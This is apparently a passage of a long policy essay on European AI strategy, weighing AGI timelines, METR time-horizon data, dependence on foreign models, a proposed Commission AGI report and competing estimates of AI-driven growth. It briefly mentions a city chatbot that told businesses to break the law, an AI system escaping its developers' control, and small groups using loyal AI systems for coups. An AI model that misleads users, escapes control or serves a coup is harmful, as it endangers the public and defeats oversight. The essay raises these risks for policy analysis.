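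The Commission's "AI first" policy asks organisations to weigh the benefits and risks, and the Commission can't force anyone to follow it. It is therefore unfair to accuse the Commission of imposing AI on people "regardless of merit". A better criticism would be that "AI first" encourages an office to start from the tool rather than the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust AGI, but they disagree with some other skeptics about adoption. They acknowledge that haste is dangerous, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But they also think governments can be too slow. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare, and public offices have less control over those answers than they would over a service of their own.

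### Copying the American race

*A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the AI Continent Action Plan as largely a copy of the American approach, in which Europe builds enormous computing capacity and strives for AGI. This interpretation is very different from the view that EU strategy is an adoption programme.

PISM thinks Europe would lose that race. From 2013 to 2023, AI companies in the EU attracted about $76 billion of private capital, compared with $486 billion in the United States. European industry has paid about 50 per cent more for electricity over the past decade, and the most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan. The race might also be futile. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely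 or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it covered only one route to AGI, building larger versions of current systems. A researcher who doubts that this will be enough may still expect AGI soon from new methods. The opinions also date from 2025, so they are of little use for judging models released since.

The institute overstates how much AGI matters to the plan, but its criticism of the computing programme is stronger. It cites a study of 13 of the EU's AI factories, which are meant to support particular industries. Nine of them covered at least five sectors each, and only one, in Stuttgart, focused exclusively on the industries of its own region. So even the part of the programme that the Commission designed for industry mostly provides general-purpose computing.

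PISM wants the EU to develop specialised models for particular sectors and reserve at least 30 per cent of its €200 billion investment plan, InvestAI, for them. That would be about €60 billion, more than the plan's €50 billion of public money, so private investors would have to agree. The institute also recommends quantum computers, which it says could make today's data centres obsolete within a decade. This is a bet on an uncertain breakthrough, the same kind of bet that PISM criticises the Commission for making on AGI.

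Specialised models are a gamble too, because general ones may overtake them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on expert knowledge. They note that large language models have made it fairly easy to build a translation app, so a government that had paid for a specialised translation model might now have little use for it. But they argue that the lesson doesn't apply to products, since someone still has to adapt the model for use in a hospital or a factory. Europe would therefore take less risk by paying for industrial data, skills and software that work with whichever model is best. Where Snabe's blueprint favours specialised industrial models, it runs the risk that general ones will overtake them.

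## The case for preparing for transformative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers to be ready to change course if AI advances faster than they expect. Negele and colleagues want the EU to work out that new course now, and their study is the fullest European argument for doing so. They claim that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, that it would shift economic and military power between countries, and that Europe's plans are too small and scattered for these stakes. They conclude that the Commission President should request a report on preparing for AGI, like the one Draghi wrote on competitiveness.

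Negele and colleagues warn that spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres could be wasteful if the technology changes direction, and they do not ask the EU to start building AGI.

### AGI by 2040

To support its dates, the study first collects other people's forecasts, which disagree widely. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI combined several formal models of AI progress and got about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 27 per cent by 2050. When Epoch combined the judgements of experts and forecasting groups instead, it got 25 and 57 per cent. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 18 per cent by 2040 for the models and 41 per cent for the judgements.

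Negele and colleagues then examine what might stop progress before AGI. Developers have been increasing the computing power they use to train the best models about fivefold each year, and the data about 3.6-fold. By late 2024 they had used most of the good text on the internet. They responded by having models learn from many attempts at problems with checkable answers. This works well for code and mathematics, but a model that learns to file American taxes this way may still do poorly on European ones.

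Electricity is another possible limit. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. But companies are reviving nuclear plants and installing mobile gas generators, so according to the study, power shortages will probably slow growth at most.

Finding no obstacle is limited evidence that AGI will arrive this soon, because more computing could keep improving models at mathematics without ever giving them the unwritten knowledge that most office jobs require. The study acknowledges this and cites the International AI Safety Report, which argues that AGI may need several conceptual breakthroughs. The study claims only that AGI this soon is plausible enough to deserve serious attention, so a sceptic would have to show that it is very unlikely, not just uncertain.

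### The evidence from 2026

The study's evidence ends in November 2025. Its most concrete projection relies on "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Negele and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, models would complete half of month-long software tasks by 2031, which might be enough to automate much of AI research.

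Models have since moved ahead of that schedule. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a horizon of about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, though METR later lowered recent values by up to a fifth to correct them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, would take between three and four more doublings. Models would get there in early 2028 at the old rate, or by mid-2027 if the horizon doubles roughly every four months, the rate Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

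These dates are less certain than the arithmetic implies. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows exactly how long a task the best models can complete. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear right answers. And the dates are for when models could complete month-long projects half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from an employee.

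Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen more evenly. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a best score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024. Progress on the index therefore seems to be neither slowing down nor clearly speeding up further, but no score on the index corresponds to AGI.

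AI companies' own figures on AI research are more dramatic. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster.

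Independent researchers found clearer limits when they gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers (Kirgis et al., *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel seems to expect AGI much later than Negele and colleagues do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, put the date at 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

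The panel also defined AGI more strictly. It required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Negele and colleagues require it only to match people at most cognitive work. The same person could therefore expect AGI in 2050 by the panel's definition and in the late 2030s by theirs. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

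AGI by 2040 therefore looks more plausible than it did when the study came out. But the evidence is strongest for software, and it doesn't make AGI by 2040 the most likely outcome.

### What AGI would do to power

The number of people available to work limits what an ordinary economy can produce. If AGI could do all their work more cheaply, a country could expand its workforce by adding computers. Negele and colleagues expect this to divide the world into "AGI-makers" and "AGI-takers", with the makers deciding who gets access and on what terms. The amount of growth that would follow is disputed, but the makers would have bargaining power even if it were modest.

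Europe would probably depend on transformative AI developed elsewhere. Snabe's blueprint counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe and Britain combined, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*.

Governments have already begun to restrict foreign access to AI technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule, since revoked, that would have limited how many advanced chips could be exported to 17 of the 27 EU member states. When von der Leyen received the blueprint in November 2026, she recalled that the United States had restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June. She added that in October China had proposed export controls on model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as TRT Haber reported. The EU was relying on negotiated access to American models when it presented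 a cybersecurity plan in July, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

None of these restrictions required AGI, so the worry about dependence is sound even if AGI is decades away. It is the part of the argument that a sceptic can most easily accept.

The military argument is more speculative. AGI might analyse intelligence, direct large fleets of drones and speed up weapons research so much that rivals would have no time to adapt. Some writers compare this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically superior coalition quickly defeated the large Iraqi army. Critics reply that Iraq also had poor training, weak morale and no allies. Negele and colleagues note that few weapons in history have changed the balance of power at once, and they do not treat a military upheaval as inevitable.

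Europe could also suffer from an AI race it had not joined. A government that feared falling behind might skip safety tests or attack a rival's data centres, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control would not stay in one country. The study also considers coups, which can fail because soldiers or officials refuse to obey. A small group with AI systems loyal only to it would need far fewer people to cooperate. The study concedes that this argument is still mostly theoretical.

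### Whether a lead would last

The argument about power is weaker if competitors can catch up with the first AGI within months. Narayanan and Kapoor think freely available models are only a few months behind the best. The study's own figures also suggest that catching up gets cheaper quickly, since the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If cost fell at the same rate, matching a model that cost €1 billion to train would cost about €125 million two years later, which a European company or government could afford.

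But a copied model still needs computers to run on. If AGI matters economically because it adds workers, the number a country gains depends on how many copies it can run. Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and America has 75 per cent, so Europe could run about one fifteenth as many copies of a given model as America.

The same delay could also leave a laboratory further behind if AI speeds up its own development. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate of a 40 per cent chance that AI could compress three years of progress into four months by automating its own research. That is nine times the current pace, so a laboratory six months behind would be missing what now takes four and a half years to achieve. Without such a speed-up, buying or copying last year's model may be sensible. Much of the disagreement about leads therefore depends on whether AI will improve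 itself, the question on which Narayanan and Kapoor concede they are most likely to be wrong.

Followers also depend on others to keep publishing models. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, so if China adopts the export controls it proposed in October, the supply of free models could shrink just as they become more valuable. Negele and colleagues doubt that laboratories can reliably prevent theft of their models, but European ministries can hardly base their plans on using stolen models.

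Renting also carries the risk that American companies will stop serving European customers. Daan Juijn, one of the study's two lead authors, argues in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that the AI Act relies on American companies wanting to keep those customers. He says they will have little incentive to do so if computing power becomes very scarce. This goes too far as an economic argument, because companies usually respond to scarcity by raising prices, and a European bank could outbid an American one. His argument is stronger if the American government tells these companies to serve domestic customers first.

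The study makes a good case that a lead in AGI could last, but not that it would, and a short lead might still achieve little. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

### Why they want a report first

Negele and colleagues want a report before large investments for three reasons. First, mistakes would be expensive, and Europe might not have time to correct them. Second, AGI would affect economic, social, foreign and defence policy at once, so departments need to start from the same assumptions. Third, technical details can change which policy is best. For example, developers recently began to get better answers by giving trained models more computing time for each answer, and a government planning data centres would need to know whether that will continue.

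They want the President to choose a lead author with political standing and technical credibility, and to let that person reach unwelcome conclusions. Draghi had 11 Commission staff. The AGI team would also need AI researchers, some from frontier companies, and the EU would have to pay salaries several times its normal scale. The author would deliver the report within about six months and present it to the European Council, because many of the necessary powers belong to national governments.

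The report would cover how to gain economically from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how to prepare institutions and society for rapid change, and how to keep the international situation stable. Some of the proposed questions are missing from Europe's current strategies, such as how to fund public services if income tax receipts fall. Another is whether events such as widespread job losses, or models working reliably on their own for a month, should trigger faster decisions. The report would also include a plan for AGI arriving very quickly, and a way to avoid wasting money if it does not.

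Draghi's report is a mixed precedent. A year after it came out, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. If an AGI report came out in mid-2027 and the EU implemented it at the same rate, it would have carried out little more than a quarter of it by 2030. Negele and colleagues answer that Draghi changed how politicians discuss and measure competitiveness, and made it harder for them to defend inaction. That is an achievement, but a slow one if AGI might be three years away. The proposal makes more sense if the EU starts the cheapest measures, such as hiring experts, while the author is still writing the report.

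They also argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays useful if progress is slow, while preparing only for slow progress leaves Europe exposed if it is fast. Expertise and early warning would stay useful, but data centres less so, because their chips would be out of date within a few years.

### Allies and the official response

Some European politicians share the concern. In June 2026, 45 members of the European Parliament, from groups ranging from the Left to the centre-right, asked for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Five of them were vice-presidents of the Parliament. In their letter, *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guzenina, Picierno and colleagues write that American and Chinese competition over AI could extend to AGI and superintelligence. The committee would monitor the technology, scrutinise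 policy and help update the rules.

The letter is weaker as evidence than as a sign of interest. It supports its warning that AI could soon automate many jobs by citing a news report of a prediction by the head of Microsoft's AI division. The Commission had relied on the same kind of source for von der Leyen's forecast of human reasoning in AI. Only about 6 per cent of the Parliament signed the letter.

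Other advocates disagree about how much Europe should build. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that Europe aim for "AI latency" rather than AI sovereignty. In nuclear strategy, a latent power has no bomb but could build one quickly. Europe would likewise keep the skills and equipment to build frontier AI without paying to match every American model. This could reduce the risk of premature investment, but only if Europe could catch up in time.

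Someone can also want more European computing power without believing in AGI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the case on grounds of competitiveness and security, arguing that the countries that master frontier technologies will define global power for decades. It calls for Europe, including countries outside the EU, to secure at least 10 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Its view that sovereignty means leverage and choice, and does not require owning every technology, is close to Negele and colleagues' position.

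The Commission does not appear to have publicly answered the call for an AGI report. In February 2026 its AI Office invited senior developers, investors and industrialists to an expert forum on frontier AI, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026). The forum is meant to map existing work and identify obstacles to Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security. That would help with the study's questions about building AI, but a group of developers, investors and industrialists is less suited to questions about wages or taxes.

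Snabe's blueprint comes closer in form, but von der Leyen asked him only about industrial AI. The Commission is going ahead with large investments. In November, von der Leyen said that seven gigafactories were planned and that the whole technology sector, from energy and chips to AI applications, needed about €500 billion, mostly from private investors (TRT Haber). Negele and colleagues wanted Europe to settle its assumptions about AGI before committing money on that scale.

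### If the premises are probably wrong

Each step in the argument lowers the overall probability. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI, if it came, would cause the power shift described in the study. Using the 41 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 from the expert judgements, the chance that AGI arrives by then and causes this shift is about 20 per cent. Using the 18 per cent from the formal models, it is about 9 per cent.

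If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent, a measure that is useless without AGI has to save at least ten times its cost if AGI comes to be worthwhile. At 20 per cent, it has to save five times its cost. A report costing a few million euros could easily do that by preventing one bad investment. Spending €100 billion on data centres purely in case of AGI would have to save €500 billion to €1 trillion. That is possible in an EU economy of about €18 trillion, but someone would first need to show that Europe would lack data centres rather than something else. So even someone who thinks Negele and colleagues are probably wrong has reason to support their report, though not every policy it might recommend.

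A critic could object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. However little you trust him, he can name a sum large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

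The objection holds for tiny probabilities, but 10 per cent is not tiny. Governments build defences against floods that have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, which is about a 13 per cent chance by 2040. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate flood risk from past floods, while there are no past AGIs to study. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of AI catastrophe for that reason. Their criticism is a good reason not to base a large budget on the difference between 10 and 20 per cent, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

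The same reasoning has to include the small chance that preparation itself does great harm. Negele and colleagues cite critics who fear that talk of a race to AGI could become self-fulfilling. A European report on the options would add little to that danger, but a crash programme to build AGI could give the United States and China another reason to hurry.

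## How far AI could raise European growth

The highest forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth are more than a hundred times the lowest. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI will make Europe about 1 per cent more productive in total after five years. In an EU economy of about €18 trillion, that gain would be worth almost €200 billion a year, or about €440 per resident. If the economy instead grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach about €67 trillion after five years, 3.7 times its current size.

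Economists reach low estimates of growth by adding up what AI could save on existing tasks, and high estimates by working out what would happen if machines could do nearly every task, including research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do. The rest is about how much the few tasks still left to humans would limit growth.

### Adding up the tasks

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and multiplies three numbers:

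productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

Each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy. If translation made up 1 per cent of all costs and AI made it 20 per cent cheaper, the whole economy would save 0.2 per cent. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, and it holds for small changes.

For the United States, Acemoglu estimates that AI can affect 19.9 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages. He assumes that using AI would be profitable in 23 per cent of those tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of AI systems with the wages they would save. Experiments with office workers suggest a 27 per cent saving in labour costs. Labour makes up about 57 per cent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 15 per cent.

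Multiplying 0.199 by 0.23 and 0.15 gives 0.007, a 0.7 per cent gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, cites a slightly lower ceiling of 0.66 per cent from the published version in *AI and the euro area economy* (2026).

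In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion, who co-chaired the French AI Commission, and his colleague Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. They assume that AI can affect 60 per cent of tasks, that using it will be profitable in half of those, and that it will cut labour costs by 40 per cent. With the same labour share of 57 per cent, the gain is 6.8 per cent over ten years, almost ten times Acemoglu's.

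Estimates differ by a factor of three on the share of tasks that AI can affect, a little over two on the share worth automating, and about one and a half on the cost saving. The formula multiplies these numbers, so moderate disagreements about each produce a large difference in the result. Aghion and Bunel get from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which published studies they use.

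Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on the share worth automating. By using 23 per cent, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be no cheaper in ten years than when the computer-vision study came out, whereas Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs will keep falling at their recent rate of 22 per cent a year. Their 60 per cent figure is weaker because it comes from a study that compared AI's abilities with those each job requires, so it may include jobs in which AI would save little time.

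An intermediate American estimate shows how much the exposed share affects the result. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. On that measure, 40 per cent of labour income is exposed, about twice Acemoglu's share. According to a comparison in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), the resulting gain is 0.15 points a year, also about twice Acemoglu's.

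### Estimates for Europe

*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (2025), by Misch, Park and colleagues at the IMF, applies the formula to 31 European countries and projects a productivity gain of 1.1 per cent, compared with Acemoglu's 0.7 for the United States. Almost all of the difference comes from a more generous estimate of what AI can do. The paper projects that Europeans will use AI in 18 per cent of the tasks it can affect, compared with 23 per cent in the United States, because lower wages make it less worthwhile to replace or assist workers.

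They also expect the gain within five years rather than ten, so their annual estimate is about three times Acemoglu's, although the totals are much closer. They chose the shorter period because AI's abilities and costs would probably change too much over ten years for fixed assumptions to hold.

In their calculation, richer countries gain more because they have higher wages and more office work. Luxembourg gains 2 per cent and Romania less than half a per cent. Across 44 combinations of assumptions, Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to 5.1 per cent.

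Misch and colleagues also estimate what regulation might cost. If the AI Act, data privacy laws and licensing rules for professions halved AI's usefulness wherever they apply, Europe would lose over 30 per cent of the gain. Since the full gain is 1.1 per cent of output, the loss would be about a third of a per cent, or €60 billion a year. The halving is an assumption for illustration, and they don't weigh the loss against the benefits of the rules. In *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, an article for the IMF's blog, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) write that larger gains depend on a deeper single market and on regulation that adjusts over time.

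Other European estimates are somewhat higher. The economist Antonin Bergeaud calculated a gain of 2.9 per cent for the euro area, or 0.29 points a year over ten years. An OECD study, *Miracle or Myth?*, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. It uses a model in which cheaper output in one industry lowers costs for its customers, and it considers several speeds of adoption.

In March 2026 Lane said that AI could raise euro-area productivity by more than 4 per cent over the next decade, depending on how fast it spreads, according to Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026). The comparisons with electricity and the American digital boom in the ECB speech of November 2025 imply much larger gains, of 8 to 14 per cent over ten years.

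| Estimate | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 0.07 | AI affects a fifth of tasks and gets no cheaper |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | 0.2 | AI can do more, and the gain takes five years |
| Bergeaud, euro area | 0.29 | Some of Acemoglu's numbers, some of his own |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD | 0.25 to 0.6 | Savings spread between industries |
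| Reuters on Lane, euro area | About 0.4 | AI spreads quickly enough |
| Aghion and Bunel, developed countries | 0.68 | AI affects 60 per cent of tasks, and computing gets cheaper |

Lane's figure may measure output per worker, which usually rises faster than total factor productivity because firms also buy more equipment. The table is therefore only a rough comparison.

None of these figures is an estimate for an economy with AGI. If AI could affect half of all tasks, were profitable to use in all of them, and cut their labour costs by 90 per cent, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of about 26 per cent, more than thirty times his own estimate. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is unreliable for changes that large, but the calculation suggests that the estimates are small mainly because of the numbers economists put in.

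Misch and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture new industries or faster scientific discovery. Pinelli's *Productivity, Innovation and the Use of AI* (2026), a Commission publication, distinguishes automating production from automating innovation, as the French AI Commission did. OECD economists also recognise that the effects could be much larger, and Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) list both an AGI revolution and stagnation among AI's possible futures.

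### When an economy can build its workers

In a standard model of the economy, output depends on technology, labour and capital, which here means machines and buildings:

output = technology × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent, because the same number of people have to operate twice as many machines. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output, and a country could keep doubling both if it could buy AI workers as it buys machines.

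Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe the loop that would follow. Firms invest part of their output in AI workers and machines, which produce more output, which pays for more AI workers and machines. If technology otherwise stays the same, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when

cost of one AI worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware needed to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, the economy would have to invest 20 per cent of its output, about as much as the EU already does. An average American worker produces well over $100,000 a year, so a $15,000 substitute would pay for itself within months. Its owner could then buy another.

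The result depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, the fall could make up for that in about eight years. The 20 per cent investment share also excludes depreciation. If machines and chips lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the economy would have to invest about 40 per cent of its output, a share that some East Asian countries have reached but the EU has not.

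The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, and a rush to buy chips would raise chip prices. By this estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

Research makes the loop stronger. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25 per cent. But if AI can also do research, an economy can double its researchers along with its other workers and machines. Output then rises about two and a half times, doubling because of the extra workers and machines and rising by another quarter because of better technology. The next doubling therefore takes less time than the last. The general condition is

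0.32 + β > 1

The 0.32 is the return to research, and β is the return to workers and machines. If doubling workers and machines doubles output, β is 1. Growth would keep accelerating even if β were only 0.7, in which case doubling them would raise output by about 60 per cent.

Some historical evidence supports this model. For most of history, more food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas, including about how to grow food. Growth sped up over the centuries until, around 1900, people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore this feedback loop because firms would build more of them whenever doing so was profitable. But data on the distant past are poor, and nobody has observed an economy in which machines did all the research.

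One objection is that Europeans may not want thirty times as much of what they already buy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standards of their country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude in most countries, without any new inventions. This is a good answer about demand, but it is less convincing about whether an economy could supply those living standards. For example, a villa on the Côte d'Azur needs land there, which AI can't create.

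Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because governments would gain so much by allowing it. They point out that England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving between the 1780s and 1840s, but smugglers took them abroad anyway. Strict European rules might therefore slow growth in Europe without slowing it elsewhere.

They estimate about a 50 per cent chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century, and warn against being confident in that figure. Other forecasters expect it much sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. But a 50 per cent chance over more than seventy years doesn't justify assuming explosive growth in a seven-year budget.

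### Why a few human tasks could hold back growth

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that tasks AI can't do could limit growth even if AI did everything else perfectly. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed the argument, calling such tasks "weak links".

Suppose again that an economy is half office work and half physical work, but that production no longer needs the two in strictly fixed proportions. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for fixed proportions. At an elasticity of 0.5, where each is still a poor substitute for the other, the formula is

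output = 2 ÷ (1/office work + 1/physical work)

With 100 units of each, output is 100. If AI makes office work unlimited, 1/office work falls to zero and output rises to 200, and further improvements in AI can't raise it any higher.

This assumes that displaced office workers do nothing. If they all moved into physical work and were as good at it as everyone else, there would be 200 units of physical work and output would be 400. Retraining could therefore double output a second time. Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of the formula that allows workers to switch in this way. In practice, a former accountant would probably not be as good an electrician as someone who had done the job for twenty years.

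Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software accounts for about 2 per cent of output, so making it unlimited would raise output by only about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, so automating all of it would raise output by 50 per cent at the same elasticity, or by a little under 20 per cent at the 0.3 they prefer.

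These estimates come from economists who doubt that growth will explode soon, yet they are far above the IMF's. If Europe's economy were similar, a 20 per cent gain would be worth €3.6 trillion a year. Spread over ten years, that gain would more than double the EU's recent growth rate. The weak-link argument is therefore a poor reason to expect a gain of only 1 per cent from AI that can do all office work.

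Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth would change as AI automates more tasks, including research. If machines improve as they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches 6 per cent by 2030 and almost 10 per cent by 2040. It then becomes explosive before 2060, unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. Bayesian Investor reports 13 per cent by 2040 for the paper's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti warn in the March 2026 version that their numbers may change.

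If people always had to do 5 per cent of tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, output could still become several times larger. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year.

Their historical evidence is interesting but fragile. They calculate that 87 per cent of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after that year. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

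The elasticity matters even more. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital can replace labour. At 0.75, automating all cognitive work would more than triple output. The right value for an economy with AGI may differ from past values, because engineers could use AGI to redesign products to need less human work. A prefabricated house, for instance, needs fewer hours from builders on site.

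Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to these weak links. Bayesian Investor also expects firms to automate tasks earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, machines gain on people by 9.5 per cent a year at each task. The length of the tasks AI can complete has recently doubled within months, but that doesn't measure how cheaply AI completes them.

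Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow economic change doesn't protect anyone from misuse. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may even make AI's risks arrive sooner while delaying its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one.

### How many Europeans use AI

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was about 17 per cent among small firms, 30 per cent among medium-sized ones and 55 per cent among those with 250 or more employees.

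The American figures look similar, but they come from different questions. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to about 18 per cent. Eurostat asks about a list of specific technologies. The American survey, unlike Eurostat's, also includes firms with fewer than ten employees. Lane says that firms deploy AI significantly less in Europe than in the United States, but we can't tell from these two surveys how large the gap is.

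Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. In the ECB's consumer survey, the share of employees who personally use AI at work rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025. Lane notes that the internet and personal computers took about a decade to reach similar levels. This is some evidence against the comparison with electricity and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow diffusion, though using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

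The surveys also do not measure the share of tasks in which firms use AI, which the economists' formula requires. Misch and colleagues assume that firms will use AI in 18 per cent of the tasks it can affect. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements counts as a full user in Eurostat's survey, but has probably automated a tiny part of its work.

### Whether using AI raises output

Lane cites an experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing by 40 per cent and raised its quality by 18 per cent. In another study, of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, those with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. But faster writing adds little to a company's output if the text then waits a week for a manager's approval.

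Studies of whole firms find smaller gains. A 2026 study of European firms, *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, finds that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4 per cent on average in the short run, with no loss of jobs. Medium-sized and large firms gain most. The study attributes the increase to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or software. Part of the gain is therefore a return on the firms' investment, so total factor productivity probably rose by less.

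As a rough calculation, if firms producing another 40 per cent of Europe's output adopted AI within five years and each became 4 per cent more productive, the total gain would be 1.6 per cent, close to the IMF estimate. If Europe went from no firms using AI to all of them using it, with the same gain per firm, the total would be 4 per cent, about what Lane expects over a decade. The firms studied mostly adopted earlier and weaker AI, and some had not yet had time to reorganise, so later gains could be larger.

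National figures are harder to interpret. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American output per worker grew about 0.7 points a year faster than its pre-pandemic trend. If AI had caused all of the extra growth, that would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's estimate. But the period also included the pandemic recovery, and nobody has shown how much of the extra growth came from AI.

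The EU's growth rate shows no sign of an AI boom. The Commission expects the EU economy to grow by 1.1 per cent in 2026 and 1.4 per cent in 2027, after 1.5 per cent in 2025 (Martinez Carrascal, 2026, *European Economic Forecast, Spring 2026*). It lowered the 2026 figure by 0.3 percentage points from its previous forecast, mainly because of higher energy prices. That cut is larger than the yearly gain the IMF economists expect from AI.

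### What would count against each model

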